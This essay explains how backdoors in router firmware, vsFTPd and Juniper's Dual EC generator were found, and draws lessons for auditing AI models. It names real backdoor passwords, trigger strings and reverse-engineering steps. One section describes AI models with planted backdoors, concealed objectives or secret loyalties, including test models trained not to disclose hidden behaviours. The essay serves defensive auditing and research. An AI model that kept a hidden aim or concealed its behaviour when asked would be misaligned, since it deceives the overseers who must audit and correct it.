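# How hidden backdoors in firmware and shipped software were found, and what that suggests for auditing AI models

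## What a backdoor in shipped software is, and what an auditor can examine

A backdoor is a hidden function in a program that gives people who know about it access or control that the program's users never agreed to. The simplest kind is a hidden master password. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares a backdoor to a hidden, unguarded entrance to a castle, which lets anyone who knows about it bypass the walls. Researchers have found backdoors, mostly through slow manual work, in home routers, firewalls, file servers and small free libraries that much other software depends on.

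In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) proposed that a mechanism must meet three tests to count as a backdoor: intent, consent and access. By this definition, an ordinary programming mistake is not a backdoor, even if it lets an attacker in, because nobody put it there for that purpose. A remote-maintenance account that the manual describes and the customer accepts is not a backdoor either.

### A login check before and after compilation

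Engineers write a program as source code, text that other engineers can read. A compiler translates that text into a binary, the machine code that a processor runs. Users usually receive the binary. Firmware, the software that comes with a device such as a router, usually ships only as a binary.

To show what a backdoor looks like in source code, Kokkonis and colleagues take sudo, a Unix command that lets an entitled user run programs under another account after typing a password. They add a few lines that accept one fixed password from anybody. Pared down, such a check might read like this in the language C:

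```
/* Returns 1 if this user may log in */
int check_login(const char *user, const char *password)
{
    int allowed = password_matches(user, password);

    /* support access */
    if (strcmp(password, "let_me_in") == 0)
        allowed = 1;

    return allowed;
}
```

The call to `password_matches` does the honest work. The `if` below it overrides the result whenever the password is `let_me_in`, whoever the user is. (`strcmp` is a standard routine that compares two pieces of text and returns zero if they are equal.)

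Very little of this looks the same in the binary. In *Password Extraction*, a university exercise built on a similar check, the machine code calls `strcmp`, then uses one instruction to test the result and another to jump elsewhere if the two texts differed. Together, those two instructions take up four bytes.

Working out what a binary does without its source code is reverse engineering. Its main reading aid is the decompiler, a tool that turns a binary back into approximate, readable source code. Given the compiled check, with all optional labels removed, a decompiler would print something close to this:

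```
undefined4 FUN_00101189(undefined8 param_1, char *param_2)
{
  undefined4 uVar1;
  int iVar2;

  uVar1 = FUN_00101230(param_1, param_2);
  iVar2 = strcmp(param_2, "let_me_in");
  if (iVar2 == 0) {
    uVar1 = 1;
  }
  return uVar1;
}
```

Decompiled code lacks the original comments, including any that would have revealed a backdoor. It often lacks the original names of functions and variables too, so the decompiler invents others. Compilation also discards much of the information about data types, as *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) explains. It reduces loops and conditions to jumps, and data structures to positions in memory. A compiler that optimises for speed may also merge functions or rearrange their steps. Many different source texts can produce the same binary, so no tool can recover the original with certainty. *Reverse engineering 101*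 describes how even a tiny program, a password check, changed when it was compiled and opened in Ghidra, a widely used free decompiler. A 64-character buffer came back as 72, and the output included a guard against memory overflows that the compiler had added.

A shipped binary still contains the program's instructions, constants and fixed text, because the processor needs them to run the program. For example, `strcmp` needs the actual characters of `let_me_in` to compare against. An auditor may not need a decompiler to find such text. In *An Intro to x86_64 Reverse Engineering*, Tindall (2017) runs a standard tool that lists every readable piece of text in a file, and the password appears between two of the program's own messages. In Tindall's next exercise, the same word appears in the listing but does not work as the password, because the program shifts each character by one before comparing.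 An auditor can therefore treat text in a binary as a lead, but has to confirm it by reading the instructions around it.

Language models now do some of this reading, and they are good at supplying sensible names. But Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) caution in *SoK* that the models can also produce clean code that behaves slightly differently from the binary. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) points out that a conventional decompiler leaves visible placeholders, such as `uVar1` and `undefined4`, where information is missing. A language model's fluent rewrite can hide the same gaps with guesses, which matters when the whole backdoor may be two lines long.

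### Trigger and payload: the vsFTPd case

Every backdoor has a trigger, the input or condition that activates it, and a payload, the action it then performs. In the login check, the trigger is the password `let_me_in` and the payload is a single assignment. Thomas and Francillon's definition in *Backdoors* also includes the source of the triggering input, such as a network connection, and the privileged state the attacker reaches.

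A fuller example is the backdoor in vsFTPd, a file-transfer server for Unix systems by the security researcher Chris Evans. On 3 July 2011, Evans announced that the copy of version 2.3.4 on the project's own download site contained a backdoor; *vsftpd in the news* (Shnurapet, 2011) quotes the notice. Any login attempt with ":)" in the username triggered it. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) reprints the payload, a function of about twenty lines that opens network port 6200, waits for a connection, ties the program's input and output to it, and starts a command shell. The shell runs as root, so whoever connects has full control of the machine.

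Whoever wrote this code made no attempt to disguise it. The code didn't report which machines had installed it, so it was unclear how the attacker would find any victims. Threatpost's *Vsftpd FTP Server Download Site Compromised* quotes Evans wondering whether somebody had done it for laughs. Even though the code was undisguised, a reader comparing the infected release with the previous one would have faced 1,407 lines of differences across five files, according to *Not In My Git Yard*.

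### Who puts a backdoor there

Vendors build some backdoors into their own products as hidden access. Most known examples come from router makers, and according to Thomas and Francillon, many makers describe such functions as leftover debugging aids or a convenient way to update settings. In other cases, an intruder adds the backdoor to the vendor's code. Someone replaced the vsFTPd package on its download server, and in 2021 attackers broke into the server that held the source code of the programming language PHP and added a backdoor, which was discovered before any official release. The unauthorised code in Juniper's firewalls is another example. A trusted contributor who is authorised to change the code can also add a backdoor, as happened with the compression library xz in 2024.

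Which checks can work depends largely on where the backdoor came from. If an intruder added it, a clean version usually exists somewhere, and comparing the two exposes the change. There is no clean version to compare if the vendor built the backdoor into the product from the start, and the vendor's digital signature on the file will be valid. A trusted contributor's change may also have a valid signature, and it may appear in the project's history among hundreds of legitimate changes.

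Proving intent is harder than finding the code. Thomas and Francillon call a backdoor intentional if the program contains an explicit path from trigger to payload, as the login check does. If the path runs through what looks like a bug, they call the backdoor deniable, and concede that nobody can tell it from an accident on technical grounds. All eleven real backdoors they analyzed had an explicit path. For doubtful cases, they suggest checking the version history, or comparing successive releases of the binary, to see when the change was made and whether it had a legitimate reason.

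### What an auditor may have to work with

An auditor of a suspect program can examine up to four things: the artefact, meaning the file as shipped; its behaviour when it runs; its source code; and its provenance, the record of where it came from, including its source history, build steps and earlier versions. The vsFTPd investigators had some of each.

Anyone could have found the vsFTPd backdoor from the program's behaviour by typing a smiley into the username field and noticing that port 6200 had opened, but few people have reason to try that. It was easier to find by reading the code, because the project distributed vsFTPd as source and the added function was visible there.

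The intruder had left compiled files in the package. Solar Designer (2011), the pseudonym of a developer at the security project Openwall, pointed out on a public mailing list that these files might not match the source code beside them. If a build used them, the real backdoor could differ from the visible one and be more sophisticated. Solar Designer thought this unlikely and proposed compiling the source on the same version of Ubuntu Linux and comparing the results with the files in the package.

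The most decisive evidence concerned where the package came from and when it was altered. Secunia, a company that tracked software flaws, reported that Evans credited Mathias Kresin with the discovery. Evans's notice showed that the package failed the check against his digital signature, whereas a copy that Solar Designer had downloaded in March passed it and had no backdoor. The security researcher HD Moore had found an infected copy on a Namibian mirror site with a file date of 15 February, the day of the genuine release, which suggested months of exposure (Moore, 2011). Solar Designer then checked the date of the folder that held the file and narrowed the insertion to between 30 June and 1 July, so the intruder had evidently faked the file date. Evans (2011) found it odd that someone so careful would leave the compiled files in place, since they greatly changed the package's size.

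Few auditors have this much to examine. The buyer of a router can extract its firmware and watch what the device does, but will rarely see the source code or the maker's records.

### Trained models and concealed objectives

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has repeatedly adjusted so that the model's outputs fit examples or earn approval. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) explains that a model acquires its behaviour from patterns in data, whereas developers of conventional software write the instructions that determine its behaviour. People do write source code for the programs that train and run a model, but neither program contains a line that states what the finished model will aim at, so a decompiler for weights would have no original text to approximate.

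A model can have a backdoor in the sense used so far, for instance a phrase that makes it write insecure code. A concealed objective is a broader notion: an aim that a trained model acts on in some situations and does not disclose when asked. It may involve no secret phrase, and it can arise without anyone planting it, since training can have unintended results. If somebody did plant it, it may be a secret loyalty, which is a standing disposition to advance that person's interests. To test ways of finding hidden behaviours, researchers train test models to have known ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models for *AuditBench*, with behaviours including flattery and opposition to AI regulation. Many readily described their hidden behaviour when asked, so the team had to train them further not to disclose it.

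Access to AI models is as uneven as access to software. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) note in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that an investigator may have a model's weights but not its training data, or the logs of its use but not the instructions it ran under. Outside evaluators have rarely if ever received training data or model internals, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). For each backdoor found in shipped software, it therefore helps to ask whether the artefact, its behaviour, its source or its provenance revealed it, and whether an auditor of a trained model has anything comparable to examine.

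## Finding hidden access by reading router firmware

Router firmware is one of the easier artefacts to audit for hidden access. Makers commonly publish it so that customers can install updates, and a single program, the web server behind the settings page, usually decides who may log in. An auditor looking for a second way past that login can work through six steps:

1. Obtain the firmware image, from the maker's download page or by copying it off a device.
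2. Unpack the file system inside the image, which holds the separate programs and settings files.
3. List the readable text in those programs, looking for passwords, network addresses and function names.
4. Find the program that handles logins, and the function in it that accepts or refuses a request.
5. Read that function in a disassembler, a tool that prints machine code as readable instructions, and work out every condition under which it accepts.
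6. Try any suspicious condition on a real device.

A firmware image bundles a header, the operating system and a compressed file system into one file. The free tool Binwalk scans this file for byte patterns that mark the start of known formats. MaskRay's Chinese-language blog post *D-Link路由器後門註記* (2013) ("Notes on the D-Link router backdoor") includes Binwalk's output for one D-Link image. The output lists a compressed SquashFS file system starting at byte 646,032. It also lists a block of compressed data last modified in June 2028, although the file's header gives a date in September 2011. Short byte patterns can occur by chance, so an auditor should expect some of Binwalk's matches to be spurious.

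Some router makers scramble their firmware images. According to GreyNoise's *EdgeLord* (2023), D-Link encrypts some of its firmware, and the encrypted files begin with the letters SHRS. Researchers learned how to decrypt them by obtaining and reverse engineering D-Link's own decryption program. On one model, Tenda changed the identifying bytes and checksums of a standard compression format, so ordinary tools could not unpack the images. Matthew Evans, in *Tenda W18E Security Research*, describes modifying two unpacking tools to recognise the altered bytes and skip the checksums. A router has to decode its own firmware, so the decoding method is normally somewhere on the device.

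Matthew Evans also bought the router itself on eBay for $60 and used a known flaw to open a command line on it. This let Evans load a debugger and the web servers from four firmware versions onto one device.

Thomas and Francillon observed that most documented backdoors are simple. Their triggers usually depend on fixed text. In a mobile router made by Quanta, for example, a background program opened an unprotected command line to anyone who sent it the text `HELODBG`. A comparison with fixed text inside a login function therefore deserves a close look, and some tools now search for such comparisons automatically. Listing the program's text strings may not be enough to identify a backdoor password, because the password can look like ordinary program text, as it did in Juniper's firewalls.

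### D-Link, 2013

In a blog post that survives in a copy at dotat.at, security researcher Craig Heffner describes downloading version 1.13 of the firmware for the D-Link DIR-100, a home router, on a whim one Saturday night in October 2013. Heffner extracted the file system with Binwalk and opened the router's web server, `/bin/webs`, in the disassembler IDA.

The text in the file showed that the program was a modified copy of thttpd, a small open-source web server. It also pointed to the company that had modified it, Alphanetworks, a spin-off of D-Link. Alphanetworks' engineers had started the names of many of the functions they added with "alpha", and those names were still in the binary. The names made it possible to tell the added code from the original, which saved a great deal of reading. One of the added functions was `alpha_auth_check`.

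Heffner first looked at where the program called this function. The code that processed each incoming web request passed the function one argument and abandoned the request if the function returned −1, so the function decided who got in. Its argument was the address of a block of memory containing pointers to the parts of the request. From the surrounding code, Heffner worked out that the pointer at position 0xB8 (a hexadecimal number) led to the web address the visitor had asked for. The function accepted any request whose web address contained "graphic/" or "public/", the names of two folders on the device.

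It then compared the text at position 0xD0 with `xmlset_roodkcableoj28840ybtide`. If the two matched, the function skipped the password check and reported success. To find where a visitor would enter this secret value, Heffner traced the block of memory back through the program to the function that filled it in. Position 0xD0 pointed to the User-Agent header, the text a browser uses to identify itself to a website.

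With both positions identified, Heffner could reconstruct the whole check. Rearranged slightly, and with comments added, it looks like this:

```
int alpha_auth_check(struct http_request_t *request)
{
    /* folders that anyone may open */
    if (strstr(request->url, "graphic/") != NULL) return AUTH_OK;
    if (strstr(request->url, "public/") != NULL)  return AUTH_OK;

    /* the backdoor */
    if (strcmp(request->user_agent,
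               "xmlset_roodkcableoj28840ybtide") == 0)
        return AUTH_OK;

    /* the real password check */
    if (check_login(request) != 0) return AUTH_OK;

    return AUTH_FAIL;
}
```

`strstr` checks whether one piece of text contains another. Anyone who set a browser to identify itself with that string could view and change the router's settings without a password. Heffner had no DIR-100 to test, but he confirmed this on a DI-524UP, which uses the same firmware.

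To find other affected models, Heffner compared the source of the settings pages and searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. This produced a list of eight D-Link models: the DIR-100, DIR-120, DI-624S, DI-524UP, DI-604S, DI-604UP, DI-604+ and TM-G5240. Three routers sold by the Japanese brand Planex appeared to share the firmware. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in its advisory *D-Link routers authenticate administrative access using specific User-Agent string* (2013) that D-Link had confirmed the same eight models. By default, these routers did not accept changes to their settings from the internet, so an attacker normally had to be on the local network. However, CERT/CC had some evidence that at least one internet provider had supplied routers with remote management switched on.

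The part of the string after the underscore spells "edit by 04882 joel backdoor" when read backwards. Hackaday's *Reverse engineering a D-Link backdoor* (2013) credits a Reddit commenter with spotting this.

Another researcher, Travis Goodspeed, noticed that a second program in the firmware, `/bin/xmlsetc`, used the same string, which led to a likely explanation for the backdoor. Heffner then found several programs that appeared to call `xmlsetc` to change settings automatically, such as the router's dynamic DNS entry, which keeps a fixed name pointing at a changing internet address. Heffner guessed that the developers wanted to reuse the web server's existing code for changing settings, but the server required a password that the owner could change at any time, so they gave their own programs a way around it.

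The firmware had been public for at least two years, going by the September 2011 date in MaskRay's copy. When Heffner searched for the string online, the only result was a Russian forum post from a few years earlier, whose author had called it an "interesting line" in the web server. So somebody had already completed the third step of the procedure, but hadn't published what the line did. D-Link issued a patch about seven weeks after Heffner's post, according to Krebs on Security.

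### Zbtlink's ENDLESSDOORS, 2026

The largest router case of 2026 began when Jacob Baines, chief technology officer of the security company VulnCheck, was examining a running 5G router from the Chinese brand Zbtlink. VulnCheck had bought the router on Alibaba. CyberInsider's *Chinese Zbtlink WiFi routers ship with ENDLESSDOORS malware* recounts that the researchers noticed two processes named `kworker` running as root. On Linux, a kworker is a kernel worker thread, and its name appears in square brackets in the list of running processes. These two had no brackets, so they were ordinary programs whose name made them easy to overlook.

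Baines's *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up* identifies them as a customised version of rctl, a small remote-control tool that somebody uploaded to the code-sharing site GitHub in January 2015 and never updated. On the router that VulnCheck bought, the program tries to reach a fixed address on Alibaba's cloud service in Shenzhen and a domain registered through a dynamic DNS provider. It tries every 35 seconds, according to AJ Vicens of Reuters. Once connected, it sends a short greeting containing a label and the router's hardware address, then runs as root whatever commands the server returns, without checking who operates the server.

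Because the router makes the connection itself, there is no open port for an outsider to find, and most firewalls let the traffic through. An auditor would miss the connection by only scanning the router from outside, but would see the attempts within a minute by watching its outgoing traffic. To confirm what the program could do, VulnCheck wrote its own version of the server, redirected the router's connection to it, and got a root command line on the router.

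Baines then checked the firmware on Zbtlink's download page and found the same component in every image. VulnCheck lists 21 images covering 20 models, with a cryptographic fingerprint for the copy of `kworker` in each. Identical files have identical fingerprints. The 21 images contain only six different builds of the program, and nine of the images share one build. Once an auditor has recognised one copy, finding the rest takes little more than unpacking the other images and comparing files.

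The earliest version on the list is V20.09.30. If the version numbers are dates, as they appear to be, Zbtlink had been shipping the component for nearly six years when VulnCheck published its findings in early August 2026. VulnCheck's researchers estimated that at least 100,000 affected routers were in use, according to WaterISAC's *Backdoor Identified in Chinese-Made Zbtlink Router Firmware* (2026).

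VulnCheck did not warn Zbtlink before publishing. Researchers usually give a maker time to prepare a fix, but Baines argued that this practice assumes the maker did not intend the behaviour. Zbtlink's own start-up script launched the program, so a warning would have helped only whoever ran the servers.

Within a day or so, Zbtlink said in a statement quoted by Vicens that the program served "solely as an after-sales technical support tool". The company said staff were meant to use it only when a customer asked for help and authorised access, and that nobody had ever used it without authorisation. Zbtlink nevertheless suspended sales of the affected routers and withdrew the firmware while it worked on updates. Baines replied that the statement did not explain why the tool had such an inconspicuous name, or why the company had left it open to hijacking.

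### Two older implants in the same supply chain

After that report, Baines wanted to know how many other brands sold the same hardware. VulnCheck bought an $88 router on Amazon from Deep Orange, a small New York company. The router was a relabelled model from Zbtlink's parent company, Shenzhen Zhibotong Electronics (ZBT). VulnCheck used a flaw in its remote-login service to gain root access, and found that the firmware dated from 2019, before ENDLESSDOORS. Baines's *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain*, published in late August 2026, describes two other implants on the device, which brought the total to three, including ENDLESSDOORS.

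VulnCheck named the first of these DARKLANTERN. It waits for messages on a network port that the router's default firewall opens to the internet, and runs the commands they contain. Each command must carry a checksum made with a secret key and the router's hardware address, but every copy of the program uses the same key, and the code accepts a wildcard in place of the address. Baines got a lead on the program's origin from the key's text, which refers to MoreQuick, a Chinese company that developed the firmware.

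DARKLANTERN answers a simple query from anyone, so VulnCheck could look for it by querying devices over the internet. Between 18 and 21 August, it found 203 devices in 22 countries, and they reported 16 different model names. Their firmware versions run from 18.0904 to 20.0622. If these are dates too, makers were shipping DARKLANTERN from at least September 2018 until mid-2020, a few months before the first known firmware image with ENDLESSDOORS.

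The other implant, SPEAKINGSTONE, makes outgoing connections, as ENDLESSDOORS does. On the Deep Orange router, it contacted a ZBT domain at the same Shenzhen address. It can run commands, copy out the router's username and password for its internet provider, redirect website name lookups, and open a hidden remote login.

SPEAKINGSTONE also contained a backup domain, which its developers had split into six fragments that the program joined when it ran. A search of the file's text would not have found the domain, so an auditor had to read the code that assembled it. Nobody owned the domain, so VulnCheck registered it and waited to see which routers would connect. By 21 August, 392 routers had connected, all but two of them in China. A single model, apparently supplied by the phone company China Mobile, accounted for 363 of the 392.

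Baines calls this "domestic Chinese surveillance technology", but the evidence for that purpose is weaker than the evidence for the access. Internet providers often manage their customers' routers remotely, and might have ordinary reasons to read connection passwords or change name-lookup settings. That would not explain the access on a router bought on Amazon in the United States, whose owner has no relationship with China Mobile or ZBT. MOFI Network, a Canadian company, sells a router based on the same ZBT model but writes its own firmware, and VulnCheck found no implants in the MOFI firmware it examined.

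### Tenda's second password, 2026

On 6 July 2026, CERT/CC's *Tenda firmware (multiple versions) contains hidden authentication backdoor* (2026) described a flaw much closer in form to D-Link's. The web server's `login()` function first checks the password in the normal way. If that fails, it compares what the visitor typed with a second password, stored in the router's settings as `sys.rzadmin.password`. If the two match, the visitor gets an administrator's session, whatever username they entered. CERT/CC listed five firmware versions, for the FH1201, W15E, AC10, AC5 and AC6 models.

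An anonymous researcher reported the flaw, and CERT/CC does not describe how the flaw was found. But the official vulnerability record, CERT/CC's *Hidden backdoor authentication mechanism in multiple versions of Tenda firmware* (2026), gives the exact address of `login()` in the binary, which suggests that somebody found the flaw by disassembling the binary. A text search of the web server would have found the name of the setting but not necessarily the password, which the program reads from its settings when somebody tries to log in.

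Other researchers had come across the same setting years before. In *Vulnerabilities in Tenda's W15Ev2 AC1200 Router*, Laflamme (2022) showed that anyone on the network could download a related router's settings file without logging in. The file included `sys.rzadmin.password`, whose value was the same as the account's name. Laflamme correctly reported this as a password leak and moved on to other flaws. Matthew Evans found an `rzadmin` account with administrator privileges on another Tenda model, the W18E, in every firmware version examined. MITRE's vulnerability record, *CVE-2024-46433* (2025), lists that account as a case of default credentials, meaning a factory password that owners may never change.

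These researchers studied different models, and their reports do not establish that the W15Ev2 or the W18E has the same fallback in its login code. Still, the account's name had been public for nearly four years before anyone published what `login()` did with its password. CERT/CC gives no dates for the five affected versions, so it is unclear how long they had been shipping. The oldest W18E firmware with the `rzadmin` account dates from July 2019.

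CERT/CC notified Tenda in May 2026 and received no answer before publishing. Laflamme had repeatedly tried to reach the company in 2022, also without success. On 31 July 2026 Tenda confirmed the flaw in a statement, calling it a "hidden backdoor vulnerability", and said it had released patches for all affected models.

### Backdoor or forgotten debugging aid?

Each of these cases may have an innocent explanation. Heffner thought the D-Link string was a programmer's shortcut, and Zbtlink called its program a support tool. Tom's Hardware's *Hidden backdoor in Tenda routers goes unpatched as company ignores warnings* raised the possibility that Tenda's second password was a development feature that someone forgot to remove.

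Thomas and Francillon offer a way to test such explanations. They distinguish between the program the developer conceived, the program that actually runs, and the program the user expects. A backdoor is present in the first two but not the third. They take an explicit path from trigger to payload as proof that the developer intended the backdoor.

D-Link's backdoor meets this test easily. The trigger is the comparison with the secret string, the payload is a single jump past the password check, and the result is an ordinary administrator's session. Thomas and Francillon conclude that the backdoor is not deniable and that whoever implemented it should be held accountable. It also cannot have been a forgotten debugging aid, because other programs in the firmware depended on it. But the code does not show who was responsible. CERT/CC noted that Alpha Networks may have manufactured the routers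 for both D-Link and Planex, and said it was unclear where in the supply chain the backdoor had entered.

Definitions differ on whether a debugging aid that a developer forgot to remove is an intentional backdoor. Kokkonis and colleagues count it as unintentional, but by Thomas and Francillon's rule it would be intentional, since a developer wrote the code on purpose. They disagree about whether the intent that matters is writing the code or leaving it in a product that customers buy. An auditor can often establish from the binary alone whether the code was written on purpose, but establishing whether it was left in on purpose usually requires the maker's records or a series of older releases.

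The rule can also catch what look like mistakes. In the Tenda W18E, Matthew Evans found a fixed list of requests that the web server accepts without a login. One changes the administrator's password, and another, `initAdminUser`, logs the visitor in. The path is explicit because somebody typed those names into the list. But the name `initAdminUser` suggests a function for setting up a new router, before it has a password, and the developers may have failed to disable it after setup. Evans classified both requests as missing authentication and did not call either a backdoor.

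Signs of concealment can help in such cases. ENDLESSDOORS ran under the name of a kernel thread, and SPEAKINGSTONE kept its backup domain in pieces. Neither would help a support team. Baines also checked Zbtlink's account against the device and found no way for a customer to request or authorise access. The lack of any protection on the connection is harder to interpret. Someone who wanted exclusive secret access had good reason to add a password, so its absence fits a careless support tool at least as well as a spying operation. The lack of protection also undermines the company's assurance that nobody had misused the tool, since anyone on the network path could have taken control without Zbtlink knowing.

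VulnCheck filed ENDLESSDOORS under "embedded malicious code", a category that implies malicious intent. DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026) reported that outside experts disagreed about whether it was a deliberate backdoor, a maintenance feature left in by mistake or a supply-chain attack. The article also reported no public evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

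A dispute about the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made monitor that displays a hospital patient's vital signs, depended on what users had been told. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that the monitor's firmware contained a backdoor. The monitor sent patient data to an internet address fixed in the firmware, which belonged to a university with no connection to the manufacturer. It could also fetch files from that address and overwrite its own programs with them. CISA did not consider this a normal update mechanism, because the monitor didn't check the files' integrity or keep track of versions.

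Claroty, which specialises in the security of medical and industrial equipment, examined the firmware soon afterwards and concluded that it was most likely an insecure design. The monitor's manuals contained the same address, with instructions for hospitals to assign it to the central monitoring station on their internal network. The monitor would connect to that station if the hospital followed the instructions, but otherwise its traffic could go out to the university's address.

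Both analyses describe an explicit path in the code, which is enough to count as a backdoor under Thomas and Francillon's rule of thumb. Their full definition also requires that the user did not expect the function. A hospital that had read the manual would have expected the monitor to send data to that address, so the data transfer looks like a badly chosen default. But the hospital would not necessarily have expected the monitor to replace its own programs with files from the same address. Unless the manual explained that too, the file copying still fits the full definition.

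## How the Juniper ScreenOS backdoors were found and reconstructed

The researchers who analyzed Juniper's firewall software in December 2015 could compare it with a clean version the company had just released, unlike those who read D-Link's and Tenda's firmware.

On 17 December, Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that during an "internal code review" it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. These firewalls controlled which traffic could enter a network. They also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic crossing the internet, such as traffic between two offices. According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), NetScreen's customers included the US Defense Department and nine of the top ten telecommunications companies.

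In its bulletin, Juniper described two separate problems. One let an attacker log in as an administrator. The other let a "knowledgeable attacker" who could monitor VPN traffic decrypt it, and Juniper warned that customers could not tell whether anyone had done so. Juniper did not explain what the attacker had to know. But it rebuilt older versions of ScreenOS without the backdoors and marked them with the letter "b". Each rebuilt version differed very little from the one it replaced, so anyone who could read machine code could compare the two and look for the changes.

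### A password that looked like a debugging message

An employee of the Dutch security company Fox-IT said it took them six hours to find the login password. HD Moore published the method three days after Juniper's announcement, in Rapid7's *CVE-2015-7755* (2015).

ScreenOS is one large program, so there was no separate login program to open, as there would be on a router that runs Linux. Moore unpacked the whole system and loaded it into the disassembler IDA. He chose the firmware for two models with ARM processors, because the compiler's output changed less between versions there than in the firmware for Intel-type processors. The readable text in the file included the name `auth_admin_internal`, which led to a function that checked administrators' passwords. In version 6.3.0r19 this function called `strcmp` once more than in the rebuilt version, 6.3.0r19b. The extra call compared the password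 with this text:

```
<<< %s(un='%s') = %u
```

In a C program, `%s` and `%u` mark where a message will include text or a number. ScreenOS contains many such templates for debugging messages, and Moore presumed that the intruder had chosen a password that would look like one of them. Anyone who entered the password with any username, over the remote-login services SSH or Telnet, got a command line with the highest privileges. A search on Shodan found about 26,000 NetScreen devices with SSH open to the internet.

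Fox-IT found the backdoor password in six hours, but it already knew that a login backdoor existed and had a version of ScreenOS without it. The password had been in Juniper's official releases for about two years or more, and no outsider had reported it.

The comparison also led Juniper to correct its account. The company had listed versions 6.2.0r15 to r18 and 6.3.0r12 to r20 as affected by both problems. Moore could not find the password in any of the 6.2.0 versions he examined, or in 6.3.0r12 and r14, and Juniper then confirmed that only 6.3.0r17 to r20 contained it. The VPN problem did affect the earlier versions, so someone had changed the code at least twice.

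### One changed number

The VPN backdoor took longer to understand. Several researchers worked through it on Twitter, and Adam Langley, a security engineer at Google, wrote up their exchanges in ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015).

Researchers began by comparing the readable text in a vulnerable version with that in the patched version. One long hexadecimal number had changed. They recognized the five numbers just before it as those that define P-256, a standard elliptic curve. In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a particular equation, together with a rule for adding two points to get another.

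The sequence lacked the y-coordinate of the curve's standard starting point, which is usually listed with the other P-256 constants. The researchers therefore considered whether the intruder had inserted a wrong y-coordinate to move the calculations onto a weaker curve. But that curve would not have been weak enough for someone to decrypt traffic as it passed, and the number in the patched version did not match the standard y-coordinate.

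Ralf-Philipp Weinmann read the code that used the number and found that the program treated it as an x-coordinate and calculated the y-coordinate itself. This suggested that the number might be a public key for checking signatures, but it was hard to see how replacing such a key would let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic.

Weinmann's next clue was the error message "EC PRNG KAT failure". EC stands for elliptic curve, and a PRNG is a pseudorandom number generator, which supplies a program with unpredictable numbers. A KAT, or known-answer test, runs a calculation on fixed inputs and compares the result with a stored answer. The message suggested that the changed number belonged to Dual EC, a generator designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that many cryptographers already believed contained a backdoor. A little-noticed page on Juniper's website confirmed that ScreenOS used Dual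 EC, but with Juniper's own constant. As Langley put it, Juniper had taken a backdoored generator and "changed the locks", and it looked as though an intruder had then replaced Juniper's constant with another.

### How Dual EC works, and who can predict it

Encryption depends on numbers that an outsider cannot guess. A random number generator such as Dual EC keeps one secret number, its state, and uses it to compute both an output and the next state. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later output.

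Dual EC has two fixed, public points on the curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a whole number s means adding it to itself repeatedly, so that sP contains s copies of P. If x(…) stands for the x-coordinate of a point and s is the current state, each step works like this:

```
output      =  x(sQ)
next state  =  x(sP)
```

A computer can calculate sQ from s and Q almost instantly. Recovering s from sQ is the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody has a practical way to solve on a curve of this size. An ordinary observer therefore learns nothing useful about the state from the output.

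The exception is somebody who knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person takes the output x(sQ), works out the point sQ from the curve's equation, and multiplies it by d:

```
d(sQ)  =  s(dQ)  =  sP
```

The x-coordinate of sP is the next state. The equation doesn't determine the sign of the y-coordinate, but either sign leads to the same x-coordinate. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this attack in 2007. Whoever chooses the constants can easily obtain d by picking a secret number e, publishing Q = eP and calculating d from e. Someone who sees only P and Q would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find d.

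The same trick works with small numbers if powers take the place of repeated addition, and if only the remainder after division by 23 counts. Let Q = 5 and d = 3. Then P = 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. Suppose the state is 7:

- The generator outputs 5⁷, which leaves 17.
- It moves to the state 10⁷, which leaves 14.
- The attacker sees only the output, 17, and computes 17³, which leaves 14.

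The attacker now has the generator's state and can predict that its next output will be 5¹⁴, or 13.

Now suppose an intruder keeps P = 10 but replaces Q with 20, chosen because 20⁵ leaves 10. The new secret is 5. From state 7, the generator outputs 20⁷, which leaves 21, and moves to 14 as before. The intruder computes 21⁵ and gets 14, the correct state. Somebody who still relies on the old secret computes 21³ and gets 15, which is wrong. By changing one number, the intruder has become able to predict the generator and has stopped anyone with only the old secret from doing so.

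With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying every possibility. P-256 has roughly 2²⁵⁶ points.

The real Dual EC generator discards the first two bytes of each 32-byte x-coordinate and outputs the other 30. An attacker therefore has to try all 2¹⁶ (65,536) possible values of the missing bytes, which takes trivial computation. About half of these values do not correspond to any point on the curve. The rest are easy to check because ScreenOS always requested 32 bytes at a time, taking 30 from one output and two from the next. The attacker computes the next state for each remaining candidate and keeps those that correctly predict the last two bytes, usually between one and three candidates.

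### The second generator that never ran

This explained how a new Q could help an attacker, but not why it had worked against Juniper. In September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US standards institute NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC. Juniper responded with an article describing two safeguards. ScreenOS used its own Q, and it used Dual EC only to supply starting values, or seeds, for a second generator, ANSI X9.31, which produced the numbers ScreenOS used. The attack needs raw output from Dual EC, so knowing d would not have helped if X9.31 had processed that output first.

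Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys*, published the decompiled code. Pared down and with new names, it works like this:

```
unsigned char output[32];    /* both functions use this buffer */
int position;                /* and this counter */

void reseed(void)
{
    dual_ec(output, 32);     /* 32 raw bytes from Dual EC */
    set_x931_seed(output);   /* seed the second generator */
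    set_x931_key(output + 8);
    position = 32;
}

void generate(void)
{
    position = 0;
    reseed();                /* on every call, by default */

    while (position < 32) {
        x931_block(output + position);   /* 8 bytes from X9.31 */
        position = position + 8;
    }
}
```

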